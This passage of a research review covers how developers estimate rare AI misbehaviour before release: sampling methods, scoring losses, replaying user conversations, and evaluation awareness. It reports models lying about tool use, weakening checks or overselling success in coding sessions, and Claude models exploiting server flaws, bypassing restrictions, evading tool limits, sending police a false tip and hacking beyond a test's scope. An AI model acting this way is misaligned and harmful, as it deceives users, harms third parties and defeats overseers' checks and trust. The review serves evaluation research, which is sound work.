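| Parulekar and Liu | Unusual inputs | Model weights and a fitted distribution of activations | Single tokens, down to 10⁻⁹ |

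Outside testers usually have access only to a closed model's responses, which rules out most of these methods. They can still use RareTrap, but the evidence for its accuracy is limited. In all four comparisons with plain sampling, its average over five runs fell within the 95% interval, but Eshra and colleagues make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

Even the reference values can be unreliable. ARC estimated its values from about 4.3 billion random inputs, enough for plain sampling to find most of the events. But an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times in that many inputs, so its reference value has a standard error of nearly 50%.

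### The dispute over scoring

ARC's importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. ARC scored its estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, which Parulekar and Liu describe as

t/e − ln(t/e) − 1

where t is the true probability and e is the estimate. The loss is infinite when e is zero, so ARC first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known true values. Parulekar and Liu object that a developer would not have those values, since they are what the developer is trying to find.

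The choice of loss can also change which method looks better. Suppose one method's estimates are always ten times too high and another's are always five times too low. The second looks better by log error (0.7 against 1), but the first looks better by Itakura–Saito loss (1.4 against 2.4). Parulekar and Liu found such a reversal in their own results. Splitting beat ARC's activation extrapolation at all three model sizes by squared log error, but extrapolation did better by Itakura–Saito loss because it tended to overestimate. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates, so that evaluators have to state which mistakes they consider worse.

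Yang and colleagues criticise another common measure, the mean squared relative error. An estimate ten times too high adds 81 to the sum being averaged, while an underestimate adds at most 1. A method that always answered zero would therefore score 1. For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, plain sampling with 1,000 samples would score about a million, so the useless method would appear a million times better. In their tests, one of the worst-estimated events showed the largest improvement by this measure.

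They instead report the log error that 95% of repeated estimates stay within, and treat an estimate of zero as an infinite error. This measure makes systematic underestimates visible, but it ignores the worst 5% of runs and, like any log error, treats overestimates and underestimates alike.

### Artificial prompts

An accurate estimate for random prompts can be a poor guide to how often users will encounter a behaviour. In RareTrap, Phi-4-reasoning wrote more than 20,000 tokens for each of the first 200 prompts, regardless of which of two vocabularies they were drawn from. In 16 of 40 tests on open-weight models, the supposedly rare behaviour occurred in at least 10% of the first 200 responses. A model that did this with ordinary requests would be practically unusable.

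The vocabulary used to build the prompts also affects the estimates. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B exceeded the length limit on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on only 0.9% of those built from a small Qwen model's vocabulary. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that model's estimate partly reflects how the filter treats random text.

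In principle, importance weights could convert a rate measured on artificial prompts into a rate for real use. The tester would need to know the probability of each prompt in both distributions, and the artificial distribution would have to include the kinds of prompts that users write. But nobody has an exact formula for the probability of a user's message, and random strings of tokens almost never form a normal request.

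Prompts chosen by researchers have a similar limitation. Angell and colleagues used leading questions to measure sycophancy because typical harmless prompts produced it too rarely for their reference samples to detect. They suggest building a model of what ordinary users write and estimating rates over the prompts it generates.

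## Do estimates made before release match what happens after it?

A company that already runs a popular chatbot can estimate how its next model will behave by having it respond to conversations that users had with the old model, instead of to artificial prompts. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. They also published the rates that OpenAI later measured in real use, so readers can compare them with the forecasts.

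### Replaying recorded conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
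4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones and freeze the graders, which here are language models with written instructions. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Because the graders stay the same before and after release, their errors affect both the forecast and the measured outcome. If a grader missed half of all cases both times, the forecast could match the measured outcome exactly and still be half the true rate.

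The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. The old model wrote the earlier replies, and the user never reacts to the new reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### The test on four releases

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out business accounts, the coding tool Codex, API use and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of how people use these models.

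The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

One baseline was OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" test, made up of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the harmful-content categories. In those nine, the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

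Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where the test's failure rate stayed at 0.0%, which implied no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, so the simulation was better at predicting direction only for the larger changes.

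Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases). The median error was a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors were roughly ten times as large.

In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the outcomes, but reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some categories are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4's observed rates ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 responses.

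### The comparison with assuming no change

The second baseline reused the previous model's rates, and Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat it. The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
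| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the old rates could not have shown. It also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, but they became more common. The simulation did better than the no-change baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results did not support the hypothesis that it would beat the baseline (p = 0.66).

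The score was the negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed counts are under a forecast. For a rare event with forecast rate f and observed rate r, it is approximately

f − r·ln f

per response, and lower is better. The observed rate r multiplies the logarithm, so missing by the same factor costs more in a common category than in a rare one. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted heavily against the simulation and lying about tools heavily in its favour, while the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out. If fabricated facts had not been on the list, the simulation would have had the better average. The result is closer to a tie than to a defeat.

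Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than the baseline, which forecasts no change, in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Splitting the categories this way favours the simulation in the first group and the baseline in the second, because the baseline is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. Large changes matter most for a decision about release, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will have them.

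Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The team did not look at the outcomes until the next day, so the new forecasts were blind, but they came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either baseline (p = 0.64 against the no-change baseline and p = 0.13 against the challenging-prompts baseline).

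Williams and colleagues found and corrected two errors that had made the baselines look worse than they were. One was a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. With both corrections, the simulation still beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but they say this should not count as confirmation because they found and corrected the errors after seeing the outcomes.

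### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast of how often this would happen was 21 times too low, while the no-change baseline was about 3 times too low. The miss is too large to be chance. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, it was based on about three cases, and sampling error could raise it to about 4.4 per 100,000, but not to the observed 35.2.

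To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations as well. This separates the total error into two factors:

forecast rate / observed rate = (simulated rate on old conversations / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / observed rate)

The first factor measures traffic shift, which is the effect of changes in what users ask. The second measures environment mismatch, the difference between the simulated product and the real one. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below.

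Traffic shift alone would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. For calculator hacking, environment mismatch must therefore account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because the simulation generated replies with different software from the real product, which they have since fixed. They regard it as good news that mismatch caused most of the error, because engineers can make a simulation more realistic but can't control what users will ask.

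A developer can check for environment mismatch before release by simulating the old model on its own conversations. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was apparently 37.6 per 100,000 in such a simulation, against 56.0 in real use. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast in the same proportion would have moved it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the observed 63.4. But correcting the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing in the same way would have made it worse, lowering it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the observed rate was 11.4. The bias measured for one model is therefore only a rough guide to the bias for the next.

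Traffic shift was smaller in this study, but the conditions were favourable because all four models served the same product and the gap between the recorded conversations and the outcomes was short. For example, the GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, and the GPT-5.4 outcomes came from 12 to 26 March. Even so, the typical category varied more from week to week under a single model than between models. Part of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions while they were in use. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, and warn that their results do not show how well the method would work after a major new feature is introduced.

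### Why ordinary tests mislead about rates

Many safety tests consist of hard cases, so their failure rates are much higher than those in real use. On the challenging prompts about hate, GPT-5.4 failed 5.7% of the time, about 150 times its rate in ChatGPT. Such a test could still be useful for forecasting if the ratio between the two rates were stable. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line on logarithmic axes to the results of three earlier models and used it to convert GPT-5.4's test score into a forecast. On non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4's test failure rate was 0.0%, and the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4 per 100,000, and the simulation's forecast had been 12.0.

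Another source of error is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Typical signs of a test were exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that it mistook for tests were mostly from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

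Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about oversight more generally appeared in 62% to 76% of samples from the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On all these measures, the rates in the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

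Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models they studied did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations, contrary to the worry that models behave better when they know they are being watched and that tests therefore understate the risk. Telling the agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect purposes had opposite effects. An agent that misreads a test may fail it for reasons that would not arise in real work.

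A developer who knows only how often a model recognises tests can't tell whether to adjust the results up or down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this its main complaint about Anthropic's published assessment of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its alignment audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

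### Agents and outside auditors

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can use tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and those files will have changed by the time of the simulation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4 for coding. To measure realism, they showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. With a basic imitation, it picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitating model also had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database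 of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

Simulated GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at about the same rates as the real model in these sessions. The simulation predicted that its successor, GPT-5.5, would misbehave more in most categories. Williams and colleagues do not compare those predictions with GPT-5.5's later behaviour, so their evidence on coding agents is more about how realistic the simulation is than how accurate its forecasts are.

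Outside researchers have no access to a company's recorded conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute by replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with each of three models. Estimates based on them had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations, and identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders usually can't read a model's hidden reasoning either. When the graders couldn't see it, the average error on the dishonesty-related categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

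The choice of public data may matter much more for coding agents. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) searched about 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that weakened the checks on their own work without permission or falsely claimed success.

| Severe cases | Public SWE-chat sessions | Sessions at Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening checks | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
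| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The same judges scored both sets, so a forecast for Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works, would have been at least ten times too high if it had been based on the public sessions. Differences in users, tasks and the mix of models could all have contributed, and the study can't separate their effects.

### Failures that the replayed conversations do not contain

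Deployment simulation can only find failures in the situations it replays. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. In these experiments, OpenAI put the practical limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. Importance sampling could find rarer failures by oversampling risky conversations, but it would not help find a failure that depends on a new tool that none of the old conversations used.

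Some failures also happen before release, while a company is testing a model or using it internally. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. The models exploited a simple software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

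In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything and making destructive submissions, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model claimed to have seen someone matching the description in the area, although the page contained no description. The website marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than two months later.

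No one could have foreseen this tip from an average score on a benchmark of web tasks. Such a benchmark usually gives an agent credit for filling in a form correctly, and the harm here came from which form the model filled in and what it wrote there. The cases also cannot be turned into rates, because Anthropic's opening summary lists the kinds of action but not the number of runs searched, and Fortune does not give that number either. Ten such cases in a thousand runs would be a serious problem for an agent with web access, while ten in a billion might be close to the best anyone could expect.

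Anthropic has published how many transcripts it searched for more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or about 2 per 100,000 transcripts. It had missed some transcripts, which turned out to contain a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others of similar severity, so the rate was less than 1 per 100 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because a break-in was much less likely, or impossible, in most of the added transcripts.

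Such actions were not rare in a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on and the usual safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%).

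Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that the model could misbehave this severely. None of them included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the environment was real. When Anthropic later built a simulated exercise of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but always after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. A few dozen runs of such an exercise would have revealed the problem, which millions more runs of the existing tests might have missed.
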